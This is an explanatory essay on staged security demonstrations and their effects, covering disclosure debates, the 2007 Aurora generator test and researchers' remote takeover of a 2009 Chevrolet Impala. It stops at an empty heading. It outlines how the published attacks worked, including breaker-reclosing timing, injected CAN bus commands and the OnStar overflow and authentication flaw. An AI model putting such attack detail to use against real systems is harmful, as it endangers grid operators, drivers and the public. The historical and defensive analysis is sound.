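# Staged security demonstrations and the fixes they forced

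## What is a staged security demonstration, and how can we tell whether it worked?

A staged security demonstration shows, under controlled conditions, that someone can make a system fail or take it over. The people who stage one want to prompt a repair, not do harm, and they usually work on equipment they own or have permission to break. Most are academics, engineers at government laboratories or independent security researchers.

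A few cases come up whenever people discuss staged security demonstrations. In 2007 engineers at a US government laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands from a computer, in a test code-named Aurora. In 2010 and 2011 academics from two American universities took control of the brakes and other systems of an ordinary car. In 2015 two researchers used the mobile phone network to stop a Jeep while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Other researchers took control of an implanted heart defibrillator in 2008 and of insulin pumps in 2011. University computer scientists showed that they could alter votes on electronic voting machines. Firesheep, a free browser add-on released in 2010, let anyone on a shared wireless network get into other people's web accounts. A team from the University of Texas used fake GPS signals to steer a drone, and later a yacht, off course.

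### The basic terms

An imaginary door lock opens when its owner's phone sends it a short radio signal. The signal is the same every time, so a thief who records it from across the street can play it back that night and walk in. That weakness is a **vulnerability**, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies deal with such flaws, counts design decisions and bad configuration as causes, along with programming mistakes. The lock's flaw is in its design, since every part works as the engineers intended.

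An **exploit** is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. For the lock, it might be a cheap radio and a few lines of code. If a researcher builds the exploit only to prove that the flaw is real, it is a **proof of concept**.

Under **coordinated disclosure**, the researcher first tells the maker privately, and the two publish later, usually on an agreed date and ideally once an update is ready. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, the published account typically omits the proof of concept, so that attackers need longer to develop their own exploit. **Full disclosure** means publishing everything, including the exploit, sometimes before a fix exists.

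The **installed base** is the set of all units already in use, say 200,000 locks on 200,000 front doors. The maker can correct the design at the factory in a week, but that doesn't fix the locks already installed. CERT/CC similarly distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of that product. The distinction matters most for physical things. A web company can repair its own servers in an afternoon, but a lock with no internet connection has to be fixed in person.

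### How a demonstration differs from a report, a paper and an attack

In a staged security demonstration, a researcher does something like open a lock in front of an audience, with the owner's consent. People who could not follow a technical paper can see the door open. Only the lock company can act on a private bug report, while a published paper reaches other specialists, who can check the argument or repeat the work. A burglar who plays back the lock's signal at a stranger's house, without the owner's consent, is carrying out an attack.

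One flaw can pass through several of these. Researchers have often reported a flaw privately, waited, then shown it at a conference and published a paper alongside. A demonstration can also show a flaw without disclosing how it works. At the Black Hat security conference in 2006, Dave Maynor and Jon Ellch presented a video in which they took over an Apple laptop in less than a minute, but they withheld the details. *Faux Disclosure* (Schneier, 2006) shares an essay that gives that name to disclosing a vulnerability without really disclosing it. Viewers of such a video learn that the presenters claim an attack is possible, but they cannot test the claim.

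### Why researchers began to stage public showings

In the early 1990s, a researcher who found a flaw could report it to the maker or to the Carnegie Mellon centre then known as CERT, which issued public warnings. Many system administrators found the warnings too vague to use. On 5 November 1993, Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post the full details of a flaw. In *From subversives to CEOs*, a history of 1990s hackers, Goerzen and Coleman describe the list as a major node of the full disclosure movement, whose members argued that secrecy protected makers more than users.

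Makers often dismissed reported flaws as only theoretical. Around 1995 the L0pht, a hacker group in Boston, adopted the slogan "Making the theoretical practical". Its website displayed the slogan beneath a quote the group attributed to Microsoft: "That vulnerability is completely theoretical." jericho.blog's *That Vulnerability is "Theoretical"!* (2017) reconstructed the story from former members, who could not agree on which flaw had provoked the remark. The blog also describes an earlier, similar dispute, in which L0pht member Mudge released an exploit for the mail program Sendmail. In a note in the code, he wrote that Sendmail's author, Eric Allman, had told him in person that that version contained no such error.

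Later demonstrations were more public. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison released a tool that copied the scrambled passwords out of Windows NT, which Microsoft was then selling as a secure system. Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw and that customers should guard their administrator accounts. By the end of the decade another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, had launched Back Orifice, a program for taking remote control of Windows computers, and had sought as much publicity for it as possible.

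The security writer Bruce Schneier gave the standard explanation of why staged demonstrations seemed necessary. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), he argued that a flaw mostly hurts users and costs the maker little, so the maker treats it as a public relations problem. He said makers ignored private reports, called flaws "theoretical" when researchers announced them without details, and started repairs only when researchers published everything. Schneier was a party to the dispute, and he doesn't give a count of how many private reports makers ignored.

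Others argued that full disclosure was unnecessary and did harm. Spafford (2000), a computer scientist at Purdue University, told a conference that recent history no longer supported the claim that makers fix flaws only under full disclosure, that nobody needed to release exploits to get repairs, and that bad design was the bigger problem. In the same month Martin (2000), in *a note on security disclosures*, compared Bugtraq's archive with records of attacks on websites and found several cases in which he thought the release of exploit code had led to the attacks. Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" in an October 2001 essay, and Schneier (2001) replied the next month in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*.

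The compromise was to warn the maker first and publish afterwards. In 2000, a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote an influential version, which asked researchers to contact the maker privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish freely. People called this "responsible disclosure" until it became clear that makers thought it irresponsible to publish without a fix, while researchers thought the makers were irresponsible for taking so long to produce one. CERT/CC therefore prefers the term "coordinated disclosure".

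Schneier thought that private warnings work only because publication may follow. The Shostack + Friends Blog (2006), in *"Faux" Disclosure*, made a similar point against him a few months earlier, arguing that makers respond to the threat of disclosure and its effect on their customers. The best figures fit that view but don't prove it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws to makers and gives them 120 days. Among the flaws that makers fixed, the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. So private reports do lead to repairs, typically shortly before the deadline. We can't tell from the sample what the same makers would do without a deadline, and the median leaves out the flaws they never fixed.

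Recent debate is about how long to wait before publishing a flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, had since 2021 given makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users up to 30 more to install the fix. In November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days, so it now publishes after 90 days whether or not the flaw is fixed. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, attributes the change to language models, which let attackers find the same flaws sooner and turn a published fix into an exploit almost at once. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45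 for the rest.

Makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers, and that a harsh deadline might push them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones. There is also some evidence against the urgency, since *SoK* found no noticeable shortening of the time between disclosure and attack. However, it relied on a US government catalogue that misses undetected attacks, because it lists a flaw only once there is reliable evidence of an attack.

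### Five possible outcomes

A company can apologise and issue an update but still leave nearly every customer exposed, so a yes or no can't adequately describe the result of any of these demonstrations. A scale of five outcomes distinguishes the possible responses.

| Outcome | What has happened | In the case of the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The maker accepts that the flaw is real | The company confirms that a recorded signal opens the door |
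| Block | A change stops the demonstrated exploit | An update makes the lock ignore signals too weak to come from the doorstep |
| Repair | The change reaches the installed base | Most of the 200,000 locks have the update |
| Rule | A binding requirement obliges makers to deal with the flaw | A regulator bans the sale of locks that a recording can open |
| Redesign | A new design removes the whole class of flaw | The lock sends a fresh random number each time and opens only to a phone that answers it correctly |

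The update in the second row is a **narrow fix** because it stops the researcher who stood across the street but not a thief with a stronger transmitter. The new lock in the last row is an **architectural fix** because yesterday's recording won't open it, whatever equipment the thief brings.

Responses need not arrive in this order. A company may block an exploit without ever admitting that the flaw mattered, and a regulator may write a rule that applies only to new products. A later row is also not always worth more to the public. A redesign that appears only in next year's model doesn't protect people who bought this year's, whereas a narrow fix that reaches every door may keep out most thieves for a long time.

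The first three outcomes have a rough parallel in published work. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* models the history of a flaw as six events: the maker learns of it, a fix is ready, users install the fix, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks begin. In the best history, the events happen in exactly that order. A researcher who shows an unrepaired flaw on stage makes it public before a fix is ready. This is a loss in the model, because users can do little without a fix and attackers now know where to look. The researcher accepts that risk in the belief that the flaw would otherwise never be fixed.

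CERT/CC's model treats the installation of a fix as a single event. CERT/CC acknowledges on its page about the model's limits that this is a simplification, since every unit has its own state. Repair is therefore a matter of what percentage of units have the fix. Two people can disagree about whether the same campaign succeeded if one looks at the date the maker released the update and the other at the share of units that have it.

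### Two traps in judging causes

People remember the Jeep demonstration because it had consequences. A demonstration that gets no press coverage and no company response leaves a few slides on a conference website. Suppose that researchers stage 100 demonstrations and ten lead to repairs to products already in use. If journalists and textbooks remember all ten, along with five of the ninety that led nowhere, anyone who studies the remembered cases will conclude that two in three demonstrations succeed, when the true figure is one in ten. This is **selection bias**, and studying each famous case more carefully does not remove it.

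Selection can also make demonstrations look less effective than they are in a simple comparison with quiet repairs. Researchers often go on stage because a private report has failed, so the flaws they show include many that the maker was least willing or able to fix.

Some good outcomes would have come about by luck. CERT/CC's *Discriminating Skill and Luck in Observations* works out how often, for its six events. It lets them fall in random order, subject to constraints such as that no fix can exist before the maker knows of the flaw. Even then the maker learns of the flaw before attacks begin in 75 per cent of histories, so a company that manages this seven times in ten has done no better than chance. Users install the fix before the public hears of the flaw in fewer than 4 per cent. The page scores a record by how much of the distance between chance and perfection it covers:

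skill = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

A company that learned of 90 per cent of its flaws before any attack would score (0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or 0.6. "Skill" in this formula includes everything other than chance, such as a shortage of interested attackers. Nobody has an equivalent chance rate for staged demonstrations, and a count of successes means little without one.

The other trap is **confounding**, where several pressures act at once and the most memorable one gets the credit. Goerzen and Coleman credit the hackers' campaign of the 1990s with helping to persuade Microsoft to change, and by 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority. But in 2001 two destructive worms, Code Red and Nimda, had spread through Microsoft's software around the world, giving the company reason to change even if no one had embarrassed it on stage. Firesheep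 raises the same difficulty. When the tool appeared, Richard Esguerra and a co-author at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that specialists had worried about the flaw for years and that Google had already switched on encryption for all Gmail users. Lawsuits and laws already in preparation can also prompt changes that are then credited to a demonstration.

The fact that a fix followed a demonstration is weak evidence that the demonstration caused it. The evidence is stronger if the maker had known of the flaw for months and refused to act, then acted within days of the demonstration, with no attack or lawsuit in between. It is stronger still if a regulator cites the demonstration in its own documents as the reason for an order, or if makers of similar products that nobody had demonstrated against left the same flaw unfixed. If engineers had begun the repair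 before the demonstration, the demonstration can at most have sped it up.

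## Did the 2007 Aurora generator test make the power grid safer?

The engineers who staged the Aurora test in March 2007 wanted to show the electricity industry that an attacker with a computer could destroy heavy machinery, not just turn it off. The test led to warnings, congressional hearings and several workable fixes. But few utilities seem to have bought the equipment designed to stop the attack, and it is unclear from public evidence how many made cheaper changes.

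### How a switch can wreck a generator

A turbine or an engine turns the heavy rotor of a generator, and the spinning rotor produces a voltage that rises and falls 60 times a second in North America. All the generators on a grid turn in step. Before operators connect another one, they must match its voltage and frequency to the grid's and line up the peaks of the two voltages. The gap between the peaks is the **phase angle**, measured in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle.

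A **circuit breaker** is the heavy switch that connects a generator to the grid. A **protective relay** measures current and voltage and signals the breaker to open when something goes wrong. Modern relays are small computers, and engineers can often reach them over a network.

In an Aurora attack, the attacker opens the generator's breaker for a fraction of a second. The engine keeps pushing as hard as before, but the generator is no longer delivering power to the grid, so it speeds up and its voltage peaks move ahead of the grid's. Then the attacker closes the breaker. The grid has far more inertia than any one generator, so it forces the rotor back into step, which sends a surge of current through the windings and violently twists the shaft. The attacker can repeat this until something breaks. Energy Central's *Do we still need to worry about a big cyberattack* likens the attack to throwing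 a car into reverse on a highway.

A study for the power industry's research institute, EPRI's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), gives the formula for how quickly the generator speeds up:

change in frequency per second = 60 × (power in − power out) / (2 × H × rated power)

H measures the rotor's inertia as the number of seconds its stored energy could supply the machine's full rated output. In EPRI's example, a generator rated at 800 megavolt-amperes is delivering 400 megawatts, and H is 5 seconds. When the breaker opens, the generator's output falls to zero and its frequency climbs by 60 × 400 / (2 × 5 × 800), or 3 cycles per second every second. After a quarter of a second the generator is running only about 1 per cent too fast, but it has moved about 34 degrees ahead of the grid, and relays that check for synchronism normally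 allow at most 15 degrees.

Zeller (2010), of the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, explained in *Myth or Reality* why ordinary protection doesn't stop the Aurora attack. Relays average their measurements and wait before acting so that brief disturbances on the line don't disconnect a power station. He estimated that they typically need about 15 cycles, a quarter of a second, to block a reclosing, and an attacker can open and close the breaker within that time. A synchronism check at the generator's own breaker compares the voltages on its two sides, but if the attacker opens a different breaker further along the line, the generator's breaker stays closed and the check finds no difference.

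### The test at Idaho National Laboratory

Engineers already knew that connecting a generator out of phase could damage it, but many doubted that an attacker could cause this by computer. Joseph Weiss, a control-system consultant, told reporters later that year that people had thought the worst an attacker could do was switch equipment off. Weiss has campaigned about Aurora ever since, and much of the public information on its aftermath comes from him.

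According to Control Global's *18 years later* (2025), staff at Idaho National Laboratory conceived the attack in 2006 because existing demonstrations of cyberattacks weren't getting decision-makers' attention. That year they damaged a small motor by reclosing it out of phase. The full-scale test took almost a year to plan and cost more than two million dollars, according to Waltman in *Aurora*.

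On 4 March 2007 the engineers connected a 27-ton diesel generator to a substation at the laboratory and sent commands through a digital relay to open and reclose its breaker out of phase. The machine jumped each time. The rubber coupling between the engine and the generator shed black fragments and then failed, and the engine broke apart. Weiss lists damage to fourteen of its sixteen cylinders. The test lasted about three minutes, partly because the engineers paused after each reclosing to assess the damage. Gizmodo reports that the violence surprised even Michael Assante, one of the test's architects, who called it "a moment of incredible vividness".

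Accounts differ on how much code the attack took. Gizmodo says 21 lines, while *Wired*'s *How 30 Lines of Code Blew Up a 27-Ton Generator* says 30. Weiss argued in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) that it took none, because the engineers used the relay's existing settings. The difference affects the choice of defence, because software that looks for malicious programs won't find anything if the attacker only sends ordinary open and close commands.

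The test showed that remote commands could destroy a generator of this size. But the engineers used a replica of a power plant's control system, so the test didn't show how hard it would be for an outsider to break into a real one.

### The warnings came before the video

The Department of Homeland Security, which ran the project, began briefing the industry in February 2007, before the test wrecked the generator. Tim Roxey, who led the private sector's work on the problem, described these briefings in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2009), the record of an October 2007 hearing. He said the department restricted the information to official use but chose not to classify it, because private companies own most of the infrastructure and would have struggled to act on classified material.

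Even so, few people could discuss it. In March the department briefed a committee of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry's self-regulating body, but barred its members from telling the rest of the industry, according to Security Management's *Slow Going in Utility Cybersecurity*. A department spokesperson said that hurrying might have created a threat where none existed. Coordinated disclosure rests on similar reasoning, but the grid had about 1,800 owners, operators and users rather than a single maker who could prepare a fix. Most of them didn't know about the vulnerability for three months.

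On 21 June 2007 NERC sent power companies an advisory with short-, medium- and long-term measures. Compliance was voluntary. Roxey, who later joined NERC, told SC Magazine (*NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw*) that the advisory was written without access to the full engineering details and caused a lot of confusion.

By its own account, the nuclear industry did better. Its regulator wrote to plant owners on 20 June, asking for progress reports after 60 and 180 days. Roxey testified that by 20 September the industry had carried out all the measures at its 104 power plants and the neighbouring electrical installations. He presented this as proof that voluntary partnership works, although he also credited the industry's small size and strong regulator.

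The public learned about Aurora on 27 September, when CNN's *Mouse click could plunge city into darkness, experts say* (2007) showed the generator shaking, smoking and stopping. CNN left out certain details at the request of the Department of Homeland Security. Robert Jamison, a senior department official, said that "a lot of risk has been taken off the table" but that he couldn't say the vulnerability was gone. The Associated Press had obtained the video the day before and reported that the laboratory had made it for senior policymakers, as quoted in Schneier's *Staged Attack Causes Generator to Self-Destruct*.

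So the video cannot have prompted the June advisory or the work at nuclear plants, which followed from the test and the government's private briefings. But the public showing could have put pressure on companies that had received the advisory and not acted.

### What Congress found

Three weeks after the broadcast, James Langevin, who chaired a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said he had reason to believe that the electricity sector had not fully carried out the measures. He and the subcommittee's senior Republican asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, to investigate.

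FERC knew little about what companies had done because NERC had asked them only whether their plans were "complete", "in progress" or "not performing". FERC's chairman, Joseph Kelliher, told a second hearing in May 2008 that the answers didn't show which sites a company had protected, what it had done there, or why it had left anything out (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, 2008). FERC proposed to make companies supply this information. Trade associations worried that the replies would leak, so FERC's staff held voluntary interviews instead to avoid further delay.

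By May, staff had interviewed more than 20 utilities for six to eight hours each. They had picked companies of different sizes and types, though no municipal ones at that point. None had ignored the advisory, but they had interpreted the threat differently and done very different amounts of work. All of them asked for more information about how the attack worked and how to stop it. Because participation was voluntary, the sample may make the industry look better than it was. By September, staff had completed 30 interviews, according to This Week in Security (2008).

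Langevin called the handling of Aurora a "disorganized, ineffective response". He blamed press leaks, the Department of Homeland Security's failure to supply technical details, NERC's dismissive attitude and the industry's half-hearted work. He also said NERC had repeatedly misled the committee about its oversight.

This pressure had its clearest effect on NERC itself. Its president, Richard Sergel, told the subcommittee that when the June advisory went out, the organisation had no formal system for sending alerts and no contact list covering all 1,800 companies. It now had both, and he offered them as an answer to the subcommittee's criticisms, which is evidence beyond timing that the episode prompted them. However, the alerts protect generators only if the companies receiving them act.

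FERC also asked Congress for power to issue emergency orders. Defense Daily reports that FERC did so mainly because the voluntary response to Aurora was weak. Lawmakers considered the request in 2008 but did not act on it that year.

### Did the video bring in mandatory security rules?

The grid got binding security standards soon after the broadcast, but they were drafted before the test. InternetNews' *Lawmakers Warned of Threats to the Grid* wrongly describes NERC's standards as a response to it. Congress had called for mandatory reliability standards, including protection against cyberattacks, in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC submitted eight security standards to FERC in August 2006, about seven months before the test, after roughly three years of drafting. FERC approved them on 18 January 2008, and companies had until the end of 2010 to comply in full.

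The publicity might still have made the standards stricter. On 5 October 2007, eight days after CNN showed the video, Langevin and two colleagues filed comments with FERC complaining that the draft standards were too weak. When FERC approved the standards, it ordered NERC to remove clauses that let a company rely on "reasonable business judgment" or just document that it accepted a risk. But Kelliher attributed those changes to the freedom the drafts left utilities, and did not link them to Aurora.

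It's also unclear whether the standards deal with this flaw. Weiss argued in *What is Aurora and why is it a risk to grid reliability* (2012) that they don't. He thought the industry would have fixed the problem if engineers had found it in a reliability test and reported it through the usual channels. Once officials labelled it "cyber security", he said, it went to different people and the industry put off fixing it indefinitely.

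### How many utilities installed protection?

On 13 October 2010 NERC issued a second, more forceful notice, after its technical team had spent more than three years assembling engineering guidance. About 1,900 companies had to report their progress by mid-December and then every six months until they finished. They did not have to install anything, and under the notice, failure to follow the recommendation would not by itself be grounds for enforcement.

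A year later, EPRI found that most of the utility staff who design and set protective relays, and who would have had to make the changes, still knew little about the threat. The government had kept the details from attackers, but more than four years after the test it had failed to get them to many of the engineers who needed them.

In 2012 and 2013 the Defense Department ran a programme to install and monitor special relays at utilities, and two utilities took part. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, written by Weiss and three co-authors in September 2013, reports that these were the only two in the country installing hardware against Aurora. The count comes from people with a stake in the project, since two of the four worked for the participating utilities and the other two, including Weiss, supported it. It also covers only dedicated hardware,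 so it would leave out a utility that had changed the settings on its existing relays instead.

The devices cost less than a few thousand dollars each, but by one estimate, a utility with 12,000 substations might need from 1,000 to 24,000 of them. At $3,000 each, that is $3 million to $72 million before labour.

They also thought that NERC had given utilities a reason to hold back from installing protection. The 2007 advisory told companies to classify any digital device that could close a breaker and harm important rotating machinery as a "critical cyber asset". That brought the device under the new mandatory standards, with their paperwork, audits and possible penalties. A manager who fitted protection at 50 substations might therefore have had 50 more sites to account for in an audit. They offer this as an explanation but don't cite a utility that refused for this reason.

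In about 2012, members of Congress Edward Markey and Henry Waxman tried to get a fuller count by sending utilities a questionnaire. It asked whether they understood Aurora, had taken steps against it and had finished those steps. Weiss says the replies showed little interest, but he doesn't give figures.

The secrecy ended by accident in 2014, when a member of the public, Scott Ainslie, asked the Department of Homeland Security for its files on Operation Aurora, the 2009–2010 intrusion at Google and other companies. The department instead sent him a video and 840 pages about the unrelated generator test. Some of the documents describe how the same attack could damage equipment in refineries, water systems and pipelines.

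### Do utilities need special hardware?

Weiss believes the grid has a gap in its protection that only hardware can close. His opponents have argued that existing protection already covers the scenario, that the proposed devices could cause problems of their own, and that few attackers could carry out the attack.

Relay specialists don't support the claim that existing protection is enough. Zeller wrote that standard generator protection would not stop a well-executed attack. *Aurora Vulnerability* (Bernabeu and Katiraei, 2011), a presentation from the consultancy Quanta Technology, also describes Aurora as a gap in protection, which an attacker exploits by opening and reclosing a breaker within 10 to 15 cycles.

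But Zeller disagreed with Weiss about the remedy. He recommended extending the synchronism check to every breaker that could separate a generator from the grid, because a modern relay can recognise a mismatch and block closing within 3 cycles. Engineers could also program a delay before any breaker recloses, so that ordinary protection has time to act. Many existing relays can do both at low cost. Zeller's employer sells relays, including one of the two models on the market in 2013 with features to protect against Aurora, so he had no commercial reason to play down the need for new ones.

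An attacker who controls a relay can change its software settings, so Zeller also suggested a second relay with no outside connections to supervise the first. At an industrial security conference in 2016, a team from the company Mission Secure demonstrated the risk by taking complete control of a modern relay, locking out its operators and disabling its ability to trip the breaker. The relay was a Schweitzer SEL-751A, the model that Weiss and his co-authors had listed three years earlier as protection against Aurora. Weiss says the team picked it arbitrarily.

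The worry about side effects is technically sound. The devices have only a few cycles to distinguish an attack from an ordinary disturbance, such as the sudden loss of a large customer, and EPRI found that the two can look alike. A false detection disconnects a healthy generator when the grid may need it most. Quanta tested several commercial devices on a simulator in 2011 and found none reliable enough for general use. Weiss replied that the tests included slow faults the devices were never meant to handle, and that utilities then used the results as an excuse. The Defense Department's trial was meant to settle the dispute by showing that the devices could run on a working grid without harming it.

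Jamison pointed out in 2007 that an attacker must also reach a control system, find it poorly secured and understand the equipment. INCIBE's *Aurora vulnerability*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds that the attacker needs to know the layout and number of the devices and whether they use weak or default passwords. Zeller thought the most likely targets were generators connected to the grid by a single line, because an attacker would have to control only one breaker, while a backup generator that runs only when disconnected from the grid faces little risk.

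Weiss argues that real events have proved the sceptics wrong, but his examples vary in strength. A local utility's reclosing damaged cooling motors at a US data centre, though he concedes that nobody knows whether this was deliberate. An Iranian power plant lost a turbine when a coupling failed much as the one in Idaho had, but that similarity doesn't show that the cause was the same. The most serious case is Russia's December 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid, in which he says the attackers tried to reclose breakers to damage equipment.

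Weiss still thinks official advice misses the problem. In August 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published guidance on keeping an inventory of industrial control equipment. He objected that a utility could list every relay it owns and still not know whether someone had tampered with one.

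## What did carmakers do after academics took control of a car in 2010 and 2011?

Academics at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego took control of an ordinary car and privately warned its maker, General Motors (GM), in spring 2010. They had only one company to warn, whereas the Aurora warning had to reach a whole industry. GM tried to block the attack the next year and failed. It took almost five years to repair the cars already on the road.

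### How one computer can command the brakes

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called **electronic control units**. One of them can apply or release the brake on each wheel without the driver's input, because anti-lock braking and stability control require it.

The units send each other messages over shared wires, usually a type called the CAN bus (Controller Area Network). Every unit on the bus receives every message, and each message contains a code for its subject but no proof of who sent it. The brake unit therefore responds the same way to a valid command whether it comes from a mechanic's test equipment or from a CD player that an attacker has reprogrammed.

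Most cars have more than one bus. The researchers first assumed carmakers separated them for security, but people in the industry told them the reasons often had more to do with bandwidth and integration. Some units have to connect to two buses to do their jobs, and an attacker who reprograms one of those can pass commands from one bus to the other. In the car the researchers studied, an attacker who controlled any one unit could control the rest.

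### From a plug under the dashboard to a phone call

Karl Koscher, Alexei Czeskis and colleagues presented their first paper, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, at a security conference in May 2010. They had bought two cars and sent their own messages over the internal network, which anyone can reach through the diagnostic port that mechanics use. These messages let them apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did, and override the engine controls.

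Critics objected that someone who can get inside a car to plug in a device could just as easily cut the brake lines. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues called this criticism justifiable and tested whether an attacker could take control of a car without touching it. Their test car was a mid-priced sedan, and its maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of that model that year. They copied the software from its control units, searched it for mistakes, and built working attacks that each gave them complete control of the car.

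In one attack, the team altered a song file on a CD so that it played normally on a computer but made the car's CD player send commands of their choosing over the CAN bus. Another attack used the device that dealers plug into cars for servicing, which accepted commands from anyone on the garage's wireless network. The team wrote a program that could spread from one such device to the next and infect the cars they were plugged into.

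A third attack used Bluetooth, the short-range radio link between the car and the driver's phone. An attacker could plant an app on the phone, or sit nearby and guess the car's pairing code. The car processed eight or nine guesses a minute without anyone inside pressing a button, so finding the code took about ten hours on average. However, the researchers estimated that if a thousand such cars left a parking garage in a day, an attacker could get into at least one within a minute.

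The attack by phone call needed no access to the car or its surroundings. The car had a **telematics unit**, a built-in phone and computer that can call for help after a crash. GM sells this service as OnStar. The unit could receive data as audio tones, at about 21 bytes a second. Its software was written for messages of up to about 100 bytes, and a longer one could overwrite the unit's memory and run the sender's code. The team's message was more than 300 bytes and took about 14 seconds to send, but the unit hung up on callers who had not proved their identity within 12 seconds.

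The researchers exploited a mistake in the unit's identity check. The unit sent each caller a random challenge, and for roughly one challenge in 256 it accepted a wrong answer if the caller formatted it in a certain way. They estimated that an attacker would need about 128 calls on average. The attacker could then extend the time limit to 60 seconds, call again and send the whole message, which made the unit download the rest of the attack from the internet. The driver would see no sign of it. The team also carried out the attack by dialling the car from an office phone and playing the tones into the receiver from an iPod. In another test, they took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and made both chime with a single command.

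### Why the researchers did not name the car

Neither paper names the car, a 2009 Chevrolet Impala, or its maker, General Motors (GM). According to SC Magazine's *Five years later, GM patches OnStar flaw*, the researchers warned GM and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in 2010. Cluley (2015), in *Millions of General Motors' cars were vulnerable to hackers*, says the warning came that spring.

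Tadayoshi Kohno, who led the Washington team, later said they saw a problem with the whole industry, not one manufacturer. Koscher said they also thought the industry wasn't ready to issue a quick fix. In a 2010 news release from UC San Diego's Jacobs School of Engineering, the researchers told car owners not to be overly concerned, because the attack took great skill and they knew of nobody targeting cars. They wanted the industry to treat the paper as a "wake-up call".

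Leaving the car unnamed was cautious, since it avoided pointing attackers to cars that no one could yet repair. But it also removed most of the pressure that Schneier thought made private warnings work. Impala owners could read about the attack without knowing it affected their cars, so they had no reason to complain to GM.

### GM's five-year repair

In the 2011 paper, Checkoway and colleagues wrote that makers had fixed many of the flaws or would do so soon. This was too optimistic about the phone attack. Softpedia's *2009 Chevy Impala owners will be very surprised* reports that GM worked with the phone company Verizon in 2011 to stop OnStar units from connecting to any internet address except GM's servers. If the block had worked, the unit could not have downloaded the second part of the attack, but the mistakes in its software would still have been there for another attacker to exploit.

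Kohno compares the options to repairing a hole in a castle wall or digging another moat. GM first tried the second approach with a block that failed, though Softpedia doesn't explain why. SC Magazine reports several failed attempts, and Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability* says that some vehicles remained vulnerable after earlier attempts. GM then corrected the cars with an over-the-air software update. Business Insider dates the update to late 2014 and Softpedia to early 2015, so it probably went out in stages.

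The researchers mostly blame the delay on poor preparation. *Wired magazine*, a 2015 post by the University of Washington's computer science department, attributes it to a lack of readiness across the industry more than to negligence. Carmakers bought finished units from suppliers much as they bought mechanical parts, and often had no access to the source code. Almost all the flaws in the 2011 paper arose where software from different companies met. Koscher told The Parallax's *Hackable software in the driver's seat* that when the team reported the flaws, GM said it didn't have the software for the components, and the company that had written the radio's software was out of business.

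Poor preparation explains why GM couldn't repair the cars in a few weeks, but not why it never told owners. In July 2015 Fox News found no recall for the flaw and no service bulletin about it among those GM had issued to dealers for the 2009 Impala. A spokeswoman said GM had addressed the vulnerabilities and was continuing to do so, but she did not respond when asked whether that meant GM would not confirm a full repair. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the cars received the update. The Parallax states that GM spent five years recalling 4.5 million Impalas, but this conflicts with the lack of any recall and with the number of cars built.

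### The car on 60 Minutes

On 8 February 2015 the American television programme *60 Minutes* showed a version of the phone attack in a segment about DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA had spent five years working with several research teams on car hacking, as part of an effort to write unhackable software for drones. The correspondent Lesley Stahl drove the car around a course while Koscher sat at a laptop. According to the transcript, CBS News' *DARPA* (2015), he dialled the car's emergency system and sent tones that let him reprogram it. He set off the washers and the horn, then slammed on the brakes. On the next lap he disabled the brakes, and Stahl drove through a row of traffic cones while trying to stop.

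The producers had agreed to hide the make and covered the car's badges with tape. They removed the name of every institution except DARPA, according to UC San Diego's *UW-UCSD Project Demonstrates Wireless Car Hacking for TV Newsmagazine* (2015). Jalopnik's *DARPA Hacks GM's OnStar To Remote Control A Chevrolet Impala* named the model anyway. GM then confirmed that the "regular new car" in the broadcast was a 2009 Impala with an older version of OnStar. In Fox News' *GM working to close OnStar security hole dug up by DARPA*, a spokeswoman said that GM had found a solution, but she couldn't confirm that GM had installed it.

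The broadcast therefore got GM to discuss the flaw with reporters. It can't have started the repair if the update began in late 2014, but it might have made GM finish sooner. GM had been working with DARPA on the project, so it may have known the broadcast was coming, but that is a guess.

It is also unclear whether the attack still worked when viewers saw it. DARPA's John Launchbury told Fox News that the team had filmed an unmodified car on a public phone network only a few weeks earlier. UC San Diego says the team filmed the car the previous August, before the update.

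The day after the broadcast, Senator Edward Markey released a report on car security. It can't have been a response to the CBS segment, which had announced it. Markey found that nearly all new cars were open to hacking and that only two of 16 carmakers could detect or respond to an intrusion as it happened. GM issued no recall after the broadcast or the report, though NHTSA had known of the flaw since 2010.

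### How much did the papers change?

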